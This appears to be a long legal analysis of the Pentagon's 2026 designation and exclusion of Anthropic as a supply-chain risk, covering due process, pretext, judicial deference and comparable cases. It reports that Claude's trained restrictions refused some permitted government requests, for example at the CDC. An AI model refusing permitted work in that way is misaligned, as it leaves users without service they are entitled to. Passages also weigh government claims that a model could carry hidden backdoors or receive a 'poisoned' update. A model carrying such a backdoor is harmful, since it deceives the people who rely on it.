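The Supreme Court recognised the general problem in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). A school board had dismissed a security guard for concealing a criminal conviction, and he said he had thought the offence was only a misdemeanour. The Court held that the board should have let him respond before dismissing him, even though he could appeal later. Even when the facts are clear, the right response may be open to argument, and an employer is easier to persuade before it has acted. An appeal body can decide whether the dismissal was permissible, but it is less likely to consider whether a warning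 would have been enough.

Due process also normally requires a decision-maker who has not prejudged the case. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), the D.C. Circuit cancelled a Federal Trade Commission order against a group of finishing schools. The commission's chairman had criticised advertisements like theirs in a speech to newspaper publishers while their case was still before him. The court asked whether a disinterested observer might conclude that he had partly prejudged the facts. By that standard, Hegseth's post, which accused Anthropic of "duplicity" and of planning to seize control of military decisions, looks much worse than the chairman's few remarks.

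But the *Cinderella* standard would be difficult to apply strictly to a cabinet secretary. The commission was acting much like a court, after a formal hearing. Section 4713 gives the decision to the head of the agency, who also makes policy and has to explain it in public. If every Secretary who had criticised a supplier lost the power to exclude it, the government might have nobody with the authority to act against a dangerous one. Courts therefore usually presume that senior officials can change their minds. A more practical safeguard would be for an official outside the dispute to read the company's reply and write a recommendation before the Secretary decides.

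A hearing still has some value when the official has already made up their mind. The company sees the accusation, and its answer becomes part of the record that a judge will read. Once Anthropic could explain how Claude worked, the government stopped defending its claim about access to deployed models. Congress, contractors and other agencies could also see that the claim was wrong, but none of this changed Hegseth's decision.

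The D.C. Circuit majority counted Hegseth's refusal to reconsider as a sign that the late notice had done no harm. In *Hesai*, by contrast, the court refused to guess what an earlier reply might have achieved. The majority could say that it had no need to guess, because Anthropic had replied and Hegseth had still refused. But he refused in June, after three months of defending the exclusion. That is poor evidence of what he would have done in February, with a correct account of the technology and no decision to reverse.

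Under an advance notice requirement, the Pentagon would also have had to write down its evidence and send it to Anthropic before Hegseth announced the result on 27 February. Michael finished his memorandum on 2 March, three days later.

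## Can a court reject the government's stated reasons?

A court can reject an agency's stated reasons if the evidence does not support them or if they are a pretext, meaning they are not the real reasons. Judge Lin found both when she examined Michael's memorandum. But the D.C. Circuit majority upheld the exclusion after considering reasons that, according to Bot Mutiny, came largely from the same memorandum.

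### Seat belts and utility shares

The test for unsupported reasons comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a Supreme Court case about car safety. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to protect passengers with either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. In 1981, under a new president, the road safety agency cancelled the rule before it took effect. Carmakers had planned to fit nearly all their cars with automatic belts that owners could detach, and the agency doubted that enough people would leave them attached. The Court found the cancellation arbitrary. All nine justices faulted the agency for not discussing the obvious alternative, which was to require airbags if detachable belts would not work.

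The Court wanted the agency to explain the cancellation, but did not order it to require airbags. A good explanation might have been enough for the Court to uphold the cancellation. Four justices added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for weighing costs and benefits differently, so a political motive does not by itself make a decision arbitrary.

Judge Lin found that Hegseth's designation had three of the four failings listed in *State Farm*. The Pentagon had apparently ignored an important part of the problem, the milder measures that section 3252 required it to consider. Its explanation contradicted the evidence about what Anthropic could do to Claude. She also found it implausible that a company would move from months of cordial negotiation to secret sabotage. The fourth failing, relying on factors that Congress did not intend, overlaps with her reading of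 the statute, under which a Secretary cannot designate a supplier for being arrogant.

An agency must also defend its action on the reasons it gave when it acted. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought shares in it while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering how to reorganise the company. The commission refused to let them profit from the purchases because it thought the courts' existing rules on fairness required this. The Supreme Court disagreed about those rules. The commission's lawyers argued instead that its experience with reorganisations justified the order, but the Court would not uphold the order on a ground the commission had not used. Congress had given the decision to the commission, so neither its lawyers nor the judges could make it for the commission. The commission then reached the same result, this time citing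 its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

Officials may later expand on a reason they gave at the time, or make a new decision for new reasons, but they may not present new reasons as the original ones. For example, Michael cited Amodei's leaked internal memo in court as a sign of the company's hostility, but The Information published it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination. Judge Lin saw nothing to suggest that officials had known about the memo earlier, so Hegseth could not have relied on it.

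### The memorandum of 2 March

The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer jointly recommended the designation to Hegseth and attached Michael's four-page memorandum. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the memorandum contained the government's entire rationale.

Michael wrote that what had started as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" became an "unacceptable national security threat" as the contract talks went on. He gave four reasons for the change, all about Anthropic's conduct, and combined them with several claims about the technology.

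| Michael's claim | The evidence before Judge Lin |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation | No document described how. Anthropic's uncontested evidence was that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. |
| Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic added new data | An installed model does not change. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement. |
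| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model. Nobody had explained why the tests would miss such flaws. |
| Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law | True, but the Pentagon's usage policy had always contained the two prohibitions. |
| Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions | Michael later traced this to the meeting of 4 December, where Anthropic discussed granting exceptions to its prohibitions in real time. |
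| Anthropic became hostile in the press during private talks | The company did argue in public, and so did the Pentagon. |
| Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of Claude in an active operation | One executive put a question to a software vendor. Anthropic took no further action, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. |

The claims about conduct are better supported than the technical ones. Anthropic did refuse a term, talk to journalists and ask about an operation, and a buyer could reasonably find such a supplier difficult. But to infer sabotage from this conduct, Michael needed some sign that the company had a technical means of interfering or intended to interfere, and his file contained neither.

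The government described the executive's question more fully at a hearing on 30 July than it had in the file. Parloff (2026), who followed the hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reports that Judge Lin asked what the executive had actually said. James Harlow, for the government, replied that the details were not suitable for the public record, but said the executive had asked whether it was right to use Claude in the operation and that the question alone had worried the main contractor too. That would make the incident more serious than a query about whether Claude was capable of the work. But judges can read sensitive material in private, and a lawyer's description at a hearing is a poor substitute for a document that Hegseth had before him in March.

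Almost everything the government offered to support the designation dates from 2 or 3 March, or from the lawsuit. The exception is a "due diligence" report by an outside vendor, dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth threatened the company. Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

### From a shutdown to a poisoned model

The government's account of the danger changed within weeks. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next sworn statement, on 24 March, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risks of new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. They told Judge Lin that the company's access to models already in use was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

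Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, called this strong evidence of pretext. He said the government shifted its concern to future models only after the company showed that it could not control installed ones. The government can reply that an official who learns he has made a technical mistake ought to stop repeating it. Michael had also mentioned hidden biases and backdoors in his original memorandum, so the worry about future versions was not entirely new, and *Chenery* allowed him to develop it. The government will find it harder to explain why he swore that a mid-operation shutdown was likely if that was never the main concern. The correction also removed the most urgent part of his case, and the Pentagon did not reconsider the designation after it.

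Judge Lin learned how Claude works mainly from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The statement was not in the Pentagon's file, and courts normally exclude such material from cases under the Administrative Procedure Act. If a company could bring in new experts after every decision, the judge would end up deciding the question that Congress gave to the agency. The Supreme Court said in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) that judges need a strong showing of bad faith before they question officials about their thinking.

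The Pentagon's file contained nothing on the relevant features of the technology, so Judge Lin used Ramasamy's statement as background to test whether the department had analysed the problem properly, not to decide whether excluding Anthropic was wise. The government had weak grounds to object, because it relied on the same statement to explain how the Pentagon tests models and had added both of Michael's later declarations to the record. It also argued that Anthropic should have sent the statement to the Pentagon instead of the court, but the company had not seen Michael's allegations until it sued.

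### When the reason is not the real one

A court can reject an official's stated reason for a decision, even one that could have justified it, if the evidence shows that the official acted for another reason. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Commerce Secretary, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that he had the power to ask the question and that the evidence could support his choice, but it still sent the decision back to his department. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the voting rights explanation was contrived. The administration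 dropped the question two weeks later.

Four justices disagreed with that part of the ruling. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before rejected an otherwise adequate reason just because it doubted that the reason was sincere. Roberts accepted that officials may have unstated motives alongside the stated one and may act on the president's priorities. He rejected the explanation in this case because it did not match what Ross's department had been doing for months.

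The government relied on a later case, *Biden v. Texas* (2022). The Department of Homeland Security had ended a programme that made some asylum seekers wait in Mexico. A district judge found its reasons inadequate, so Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas reconsidered and ended the programme again, with a longer explanation. Texas and Missouri argued that he had made up his mind before reconsidering. The Supreme Court said that an official may prefer one result from the start, and it saw no sign that Mayorkas had hidden his real reasons.

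In the government's view, Hegseth's post of 27 February likewise expressed only a preference, which the formal process then tested. Judge Lin thought the timing ruled this out. The Supreme Court had given weight to the six weeks that Mayorkas's department spent reconsidering a question it had already studied. Here, Michael finished his memorandum on the first business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the determination on the second. Before the dispute, several agencies had worked with Anthropic for years without recording any supply chain concerns.

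The speed alone would prove little, because Michael had been negotiating with the company since December and a department that fears sabotage ought to act fast. The wording of Hegseth's post is more damaging, because he directed the department to designate Anthropic a risk rather than to find out whether it was one. That left Michael to find reasons for a conclusion his superior had already announced.

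On 4 March, two days after calling Amodei's company hostile, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. He seems to have attached new contract language, and he hoped it would work "as I am running out of time". The email was outside the Pentagon's file, but Judge Lin admitted it because the file already contained significant evidence of pretext, which courts in the Ninth Circuit treat as a form of bad faith. She said she would have reached the same conclusion without the email.

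The email's value as evidence depends on which danger the government had in mind. If Michael feared that Anthropic would secretly poison a model, better contract wording could not have reassured him, and he should not have been close to a deal. But if he feared that Anthropic would restrict what the military did with Claude, a contract without restrictions would have removed much of the problem. He could then recommend exclusion on Monday and still hope for an agreement on Wednesday. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is also consistent with this second fear. Judge Lin thought it inconsistent to call a company essential one week and a saboteur the next, but forcing a supplier to drop its restrictions makes sense if the restrictions are the danger. The email is therefore strong evidence against the reason the government needed under section 3252, and much weaker evidence against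 the one it needed under section 4713.

Judge Lin also asked why agencies were working with Anthropic on Mythos if the company was a threat. At the July hearing, she asked whether any of them had expanded their use of Claude. Harlow declined to give a substantive answer that day. He said the question called for sensitive information about events after the March decision, which the Pentagon could not have considered at the time.

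### Claude as a black box

The government's best general argument is that a loss of trust matters more with an AI company than with a rifle maker, because the Pentagon has to rely on trust where it would normally rely on inspection. Harlow told Judge Lin that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that the manufacturer followed the specifications, but cannot do that with Claude. Huamani (2026) quotes the government's description of such models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. The Pentagon also needs new versions regularly, and each one gives the developer another opportunity to add a restriction without mentioning it.

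Judge Lin asked whether drones were so different, since a manufacturer could hide a self-destruct function in the software of any shipment. Mongan accepted that models may be unusually opaque and that developers know more about them than customers do, but said the same was true of every frontier AI company's models. If opacity made a supplier a risk, the Pentagon would also have to exclude whichever lab replaced Anthropic. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

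Harlow accepted that the Pentagon needed specific facts to explain why it had lost trust in Anthropic. He listed the refusal of the contract term, the question about the operation, the company's disclosures about the negotiations, and its leaders' hostility to the department. He also cited the 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example of a built-in restriction blocking a permitted use. Mongan answered that a real saboteur would promise whatever the customer wanted and do the damage later, rather than take a public stand on principle.

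His point is a strong reply to the fear of deliberate sabotage, but a weaker one to Harlow's narrower worry that Anthropic might build a "corporate moral judgment" into a future model. A company that says some military uses are wrong gives its customer reason to wonder what it will train the next version to refuse. Even so, the Pentagon would be using the company's candour as evidence against it. A competitor that accepted "all lawful uses" but trained its model to refuse the same requests would look safer until someone made one of those requests.

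Testing is the obvious way to find out how a model behaves, and the Pentagon already ran realistic prompts through each new model before using it. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, so the government may have had a good argument that they were not enough. But it offered no evidence for it in the California case, and Michael had not mentioned the tests in his memorandum.

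### Why the D.C. Circuit found "ample support"

The D.C. Circuit's opinion relies on three facts. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The third fact is a recent dispute about whether the contract barred using Claude in an operation overseas.

The first fact is well supported and matters most. Judge Katsas quoted Anthropic's own executives on it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, had said that the company trains Claude to follow "normative principles", including respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written about giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A company that deliberately shapes its product's values can presumably make the product reluctant to take part in surveillance or autonomous killing. Under the majority's reading of section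 4713, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic would do this secretly or with bad intentions.

The other two facts are weaker. The government's known example of a refused task came from the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the commercial model. Courthouse News reports that the Pentagon said Claude had also refused some requests from the Pentagon itself. In California, though, Judge Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence that its government customers had given only positive feedback outside the contract talks. The two courts also described the overseas operation differently, Katsas as a dispute over the contract and Lin as one question from one executive.

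Katsas considered the government's motive when he rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had punished it for speaking. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes him pointing out that the company had advocated AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had kept giving it work. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic turned down the contract term. He gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, noting that Hegseth's underlying complaint was about the refusal and the "veto power" it implied. The majority therefore read the post as confirming the stated reason, while Judge Lin treated it as proof that the government chose the outcome first and came up with the reasons afterwards.

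Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused the term, and he decided before anyone had analysed the risk. The majority could accept this because, on its reading of section 4713, the restrictions that Anthropic refused to give up were evidence of the risk. In California, the government had to show a danger of sabotage, which was not the reason Hegseth gave. The second half of the majority's account is still too generous, because *State Farm* requires an agency to examine the relevant facts before it decides, even when its motive is exactly what it claims.

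The Pentagon's refusal in June to reconsider may have helped its case. Under *Chenery*, the worry about future models might count as an after-the-fact justification for the March decision, but officials could properly rely on it in a new decision made after Anthropic had replied.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the think tank AFPI, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. He agreed with Judge Lin that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review, but he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer fairly describes a problem for commanders, but it is less clear that Michael documented it, since he spent much of his four pages on a kind of access that Anthropic did not have.

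### Would a better memorandum have worked?

One objection to this kind of review is that it tests paperwork. On that view, Hegseth lost in California because he posted first and his staff wrote in a hurry, and a more careful Secretary could do the same to the next company and win. The government made a similar argument at the July hearing, when Harlow asked Judge Lin to leave the designation in force if she found it defective, because the Pentagon would probably fix the problems and reach the same decision. Mongan replied that the errors were too serious to leave the designation in force. He had already told her that the Pentagon had no viable way to designate the company lawfully.

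Good advice would have prevented many of the defects. Hegseth could have asked for a risk assessment before he announced the result. An engineer could have told Michael that Anthropic had no access to installed models. That would have kept the false claim out of the memorandum, and the government would not have had to change its story. Staff could have written two pages on milder measures. A lawyer would have deleted the complaint about the press and told Michael not to negotiate with a company he had just called a threat, or at least to explain in the memorandum why a deal would remove the danger.

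A careful author would still have had to explain why a company the Pentagon had vetted for 18 months had become a potential saboteur. The true reason was that the company had refused a contract term and said so publicly. Stating that clearly would not have helped the government under section 3252 as Judge Lin read it, but it would have helped a great deal under section 4713, where the majority accepted the refusal as a real reason and the built-in restrictions as a real risk. A well-advised Secretary would therefore choose section 4713 and describe the restrictions plainly, without mentioning backdoors.

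Careful drafting also works better for an official who has been discreet. Judges found the mismatch in the census case through internal emails, and Hegseth published much of the evidence against himself. An official who gives instructions by telephone and waits a month before signing leaves a company with far less evidence. But he still needs colleagues willing to put the reason in writing. Ross's staff sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration courts office before the Civil Rights Division provided one, and those failed attempts became part of the evidence that the reason was contrived.

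## How much do judges defer when the executive cites national security?

A carefully written memorandum protects an official only as far as the judge trusts it, and judges trust officials more on national security. Lawyers call this deference, which means the judge accepts an official's answer to a question that the judge might have answered differently. Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority both accepted that they owed the Pentagon some deference, but they deferred on different matters.

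### Threats, facts and the meaning of statutes

Suppose the agency that barred Larkfield Systems gives the court a fuller explanation. It says that the spare-parts program stores an unprotected copy of every order, that a foreign intelligence service would probably try to steal those copies, and that the word "product" in the statute covers Larkfield's telephone helpline. The court would defer most to the prediction about theft, because nobody can prove what a foreign intelligence service will do. It would defer somewhat less on whether the program stores unprotected copies, because an engineer could easily check. It would not defer on whether a helpline is a "product", because judges routinely decide what Congress meant.

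The Supreme Court deferred heavily to the executive in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of old convictions and past drinking problems, then dismissed him because his job required clearance. He asked the board that hears civil servants' appeals to decide whether the refusal was justified. The Court held, 5–3, that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether Egan was trustworthy. It left predictions about who might betray secrets to officials with experience of making them.

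*Egan* is of only limited help to the government against a company. The case was about access to secrets, to which nobody has a right, and the Court told judges to hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress did so for section 4713 when it gave the D.C. Circuit the power to review exclusions. Courts can sometimes review even a clearance decision. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* describes how Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Ali concluded that officials had removed it in retaliation for that work, and he did not need to decide whether Zaid could keep a secret to reach that conclusion.

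In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court also deferred to the government on facts. An American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the State Department lists as a terrorist organisation, to petition the United Nations and settle disputes peacefully. A federal statute made that training a crime. The government argued that even peaceful help frees a terrorist group's resources for violence and makes the group look legitimate, and it relied partly on a sworn statement by a State Department official. The Court accepted the argument, 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges are badly placed to gather evidence on such matters and should not demand hard proof of every link. But he also wrote that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", and the Court did not defer to the government on what the First Amendment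 means. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, saw no evidence that this kind of teaching had helped terrorists.

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the challengers questioned the President's motive. As a candidate, Trump had called for a ban on Muslims entering the country, and in office he restricted entry from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. The Court upheld the restrictions, 5–4. As Just Security explains, it assumed it could consider evidence beyond the order's text, but asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to the government's stated aim. A year later, the Court rejected the government's contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. It has not said which approach applies when an agency uses a security power against a domestic company and the record suggests a pretext. The travel case is a weak guide because it concerned foreigners seeking to enter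 the country, an area where presidents have unusually wide power.

*Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes. The case began when herring fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for federal observers on their boats. The statute did not clearly settle who should pay, and the lower courts had accepted the agency's reading as reasonable. The Supreme Court's opinion makes no exception for national security, but it preserves deference on facts and policy, and Congress can still leave a choice to an agency.

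How far a judge defers then depends largely on how the judge classifies the claim. Michael's warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation combined a prediction about the company's behaviour with a claim about what it could technically do. A judge can defer to the prediction and still ask whether the shutdown is possible, as Judge Lin did. If the judge treats the whole warning as one threat assessment, any plain factual mistake in it receives the deference meant for difficult forecasts.

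### The refusal to pause the exclusion

Deference also affects emergency requests, in which judges weigh the harm to each side before deciding who is right. On 8 April 2026, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao unanimously refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case proceeded. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult", found no precedent that helped much in answering them, and expressed no view on who would win. They refused solely because they thought a suspension would harm the government and the public more than it would help Anthropic.

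The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, even if it won, which counts as irreparable harm. But they treated almost all of Anthropic's interests as financial. They said an advance hearing would help the company only by letting it keep its contracts, and that Anthropic had not shown that the measures had made it speak less freely. They also cited Amodei's public statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and his remark to employees that the company was now second in the App Store.

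On the government's side, the judges considered the harm of making the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a conflict. They noted that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic for updates, and that relations were so bad that Amodei had publicly called some of the department's statements "straight up lies". They therefore weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology in wartime. Citing *Trump v. Hawaii*, they added that they "do not lightly override" the department's judgments on national security.

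Almost no company could win on those terms, and they make the government's burden look heavier than it was. Even with the exclusion suspended, the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude by ordinary means, and Hegseth had planned to keep using it for up to six months. The judges had a better point about contractors, because without the exclusion the Pentagon would have needed another way to keep Claude out of contractors' defence work.

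In the order, the judges told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery, so they did not treat the technology as a matter for the Pentagon alone. They also sped up the case because they thought the company had raised "substantial challenges".

### What the September majority deferred to

At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The government had told them that he acted well within the discretion the statute gave him, according to *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026).

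Katsas wrote in his September opinion that the Pentagon gets "more deference" on questions involving "assessments of national security" (quoted by CCIA). Arbitrary-and-capricious review already gives officials broad discretion, so Anthropic had very little left to argue once a question counted as one of security. According to Krumins and Ligon, the majority concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his responsibility.

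The majority interpreted section 4713's definition itself, as *Loper Bright* requires, rather than simply accepting the Pentagon's reading. But because it read the definition broadly, it only had to consider whether Anthropic's open restrictions were dangerous enough to justify excluding the company, whereas Judge Lin could ask for evidence pointing to sabotage. The majority's question is mostly about how much risk to accept, and courts defer to officials most on that kind of judgment. Independent interpretation can therefore help the government as much as the old deference did, if the judge reads the statute broadly.

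Anthropic itself had described how it trains Claude, so deference in that case mattered less to the facts than to whether a milder measure would have worked. Judge Lin agreed that courts owe the government deference on important security questions. But CCIA quotes her as finding an "empty invocation of national security", and she thought the Pentagon had produced hardly any assessment for her to defer to.

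### How other companies have fared

Companies have beaten the Pentagon even in cases about China. In January 2021 the Pentagon labelled Xiaomi, one of the world's largest smartphone makers, a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have forced Americans to stop investing in it. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence, and on an award its founder had received from a Chinese ministry for helping to build "socialism with Chinese characteristics". The ministry had given the same award to hundreds of other entrepreneurs. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the label in March. He doubted the Pentagon's claim of urgency because it had not used the power for about twenty years after Congress granted it.

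Two months later Contreras also ruled for Luokung, a Chinese mapping company that had been given the same label. The statute covered firms "affiliated with" the Chinese military, and he read that phrase as requiring common ownership or effective control. The Pentagon's evidence showed neither. His reading of the statute therefore mattered as much as the weakness of the evidence.

DJI had a harder case because soldiers plainly use its drones. In September 2025, Judge Paul Friedman rejected several of the Pentagon's grounds for listing it as a Chinese military company but upheld the listing on others. DJI's policy against military use did not help, since fighters in Ukraine were using modified DJI drones. Less than a year later, the D.C. Circuit decided the appeal in DJI's favor.

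In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected TikTok's challenge to a 2024 Act of Congress that required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or lose access to app stores and web hosting in the United States. The Court gave substantial respect to the government's judgment that China might use the app to collect data on some 170 million American users. Congress had debated the danger, and officials had spent years negotiating with the company over a possible remedy.

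In 2020, a judge in Washington blocked the Commerce Department's attempt to ban TikTok under the president's emergency powers, because the emergency statute does not let officials regulate personal communications or the exchange of information. The worry about Chinese access to data was much the same in 2025, when TikTok lost. But the comparison is imperfect, because TikTok relied on a limit in the statute in 2020 and had to rely on the Constitution in 2025.

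| Company | Measure | Court | Outcome | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ralls (2014) | President's order to sell wind farm companies | D.C. Circuit | Won the right to see and answer unclassified evidence | Settled in 2015 and agreed to sell |
| Kaspersky (2018) | Congress's ban on its software in federal systems | D.C. Circuit | Lost | Commerce Department banned US sales in 2024 |
| TikTok (2020) | Commerce Department ban on the app | District court, Washington | Won temporary orders | President Biden withdrew the underlying order in 2021 |
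| Xiaomi (2021) | "Communist Chinese military company" label | District court, Washington | Won a temporary order | Pentagon agreed to drop the label in May 2021 |
| Luokung (2021) | Same label | District court, Washington | Won a temporary order | A replacement list in June 2021 left it out |
| Huawei (2021) | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ban on buying its equipment with certain subsidies | Fifth Circuit | Lost | FCC stopped approving its new equipment in 2022 |
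| China Telecom Americas (2022) | FCC withdrawal of its permission to provide phone services | D.C. Circuit | Lost | The withdrawal stood |
| TikTok (2025) | Act of Congress requiring a sale | Supreme Court | Lost | President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement; a joint venture took over the US business in January 2026 |
| DJI (2025–26) | Chinese military company list | District court, Washington, then D.C. Circuit | Lost, then won on appeal | FCC had separately stopped approving new foreign-made drones in December 2025 |
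| Hesai (2026) | Same list | D.C. Circuit | Won the right to a hearing | Stayed on the list |
| Anthropic (2026) | Government-wide ban and section 3252 designation; section 4713 exclusion | District court, California; D.C. Circuit | Won most claims in California; lost in the D.C. Circuit | Exclusion remains; rehearing petition pending in November |

The companies that lost had mostly faced either Congress or a slow and careful agency. Congress named Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and TikTok in statutes. The FCC gave Huawei and China Telecom months to respond in writing before it made its final decisions. The companies that won had generally faced an official who went beyond the statute, had little evidence in the record, or failed to hear them properly. By that pattern, Anthropic should have won both cases. The Pentagon excluded it without a prior hearing, on the basis of a four-page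 memorandum, and no Act of Congress named it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern, though the breadth of section 4713 and the military's existing use of Claude partly explain it.

Foreign ownership predicts who wins less than one might expect. Chinese companies won several of these cases, and Anthropic, an American company, lost one. Foreign control probably matters because it makes the feared threat easier to believe. The FCC could point out that the Chinese state ultimately owned China Telecom. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon had no foreign government to cite, so it had to argue from the company's own behaviour.

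The effect of the choice of court is hard to measure. Xiaomi and Luokung had the same judge, so their victories are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Anthropic got different results in two courts, but under different statutes. DJI's two results are a cleaner comparison because the appeals court was reviewing the same listing.

These cases are a poor basis for calculating a success rate because they are few and prominent, and companies are more likely to sue when the government's file looks weak. The government also settles some weak cases before a judge rules. AMEC, a Chinese company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment, sued over its place on the Pentagon's list in August 2024, and the Pentagon removed it that December. Companies that give in to a threat never appear in the court records.

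### The arguments for and against deference

Defenders of deference argue that officials have expertise judges lack. Military officers know what happens when a system fails in combat, and intelligence officials see patterns that a judge who rarely hears such cases will miss. Defenders also argue that a judge who wrongly blocks an exclusion may leave a dangerous product in place, while the officials take the blame. Justice Thomas warned in his census dissent that political opponents can always accuse the executive of bad faith, so judges who look for pretext will face a stream of such claims.

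Expertise is a good reason to trust officials who have used it. The Navy in *Egan* had people whose job was to assess clearances, but Michael's memorandum got a basic point about the technology wrong. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials also disagree with the Pentagon and urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Serving officials have newer information and bear the responsibility, so the views of former officials don't simply override theirs. But the disagreement makes it harder to treat the exclusion as a straightforward product of military expertise.

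Secrecy is another common argument for deference, because officials may be unable to explain a threat without revealing how they learned of it. Judges can solve much of this problem by reading classified material in private. In the TikTok case, the government filed classified evidence, but the Supreme Court based its decision on the public record alone. Secrecy is a better reason to defer when officials show the judge classified evidence than when they file their whole record publicly, as they did in the California case.

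The argument that elected officials should make military decisions is harder to answer. Joel Thayer of AFPI says that "those most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". Voters can remove a president who makes bad military decisions, but not a judge or Anthropic's chief executive. This is a strong reason to let the Pentagon decide which uses of AI it wants and reject suppliers that won't allow them. It is a weaker reason to excuse officials from the conditions in a supply chain statute, because voters also elected the Congress that wrote those conditions.

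Critics reply that officials can easily invoke national security. *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026) reports that nearly 150 former judges told the D.C. Circuit that courts should not defer to the executive merely because it invokes national security. If the label alone earned deference, officials would have a reason to attach it to ordinary disputes about price, politics or contract terms. The aftermath of the TikTok ruling also suggests some caution about claims of urgency. The government persuaded the Supreme Court that the danger justified a January 2025 deadline, then did not enforce the deadline for a year.

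As a compromise, Just Security proposes that judges defer to operational decisions, such as whether to use Claude in a military system, but look more closely when officials impose a legal penalty. In those cases, judges would ask whether the penalty fits the danger the statute addresses and whether the record supports the stated reason. Under *Egan*, they would still defer to decisions about access to classified information.

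This would handle the clearest cases well. The President's ban reached agencies with no military role, and Hegseth's post reached contractors' private business, so both look like penalties. The section 4713 exclusion is harder to classify. A judge could reasonably call it operational, because it covers only the Pentagon's own work. But it also publicly marks the company as a security risk and cancels its contracts, which the Pentagon could have avoided by changing suppliers in the ordinary way. Judges would still have to decide how much of the measure the military needed, and the two courts differed on that question.

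### Would the full D.C. Circuit see it differently?

Three-judge panels normally decide cases in the D.C. Circuit, but a majority of the active judges can vote to have the full court rehear a case. Morse expects them to do so in Anthropic's case because the full court has reheard earlier panel rulings that favoured the executive. In 2020, a panel ordered a judge to dismiss the criminal case against Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, as the Justice Department wanted, but the full court reversed that ruling.

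The full D.C. Circuit has intervened repeatedly since Trump returned to office. In April 2025 it voted 7–4 in *Cathy A. Harris v. Scott Bessent* (2025) to restore two federal board members he had dismissed, reversing an earlier ruling, Fox News reported. That December it agreed to rehear a case about mass dismissals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and cancelled the panel's opinion, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit grants en banc review, maintains district court injunction* (2025). Katsas and Rao, who also ruled against Anthropic, had formed the panel's majority. Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump’s Bid to Dismantle CFPB* explains that they had held, among other things, that the challengers had not identified a final agency action.

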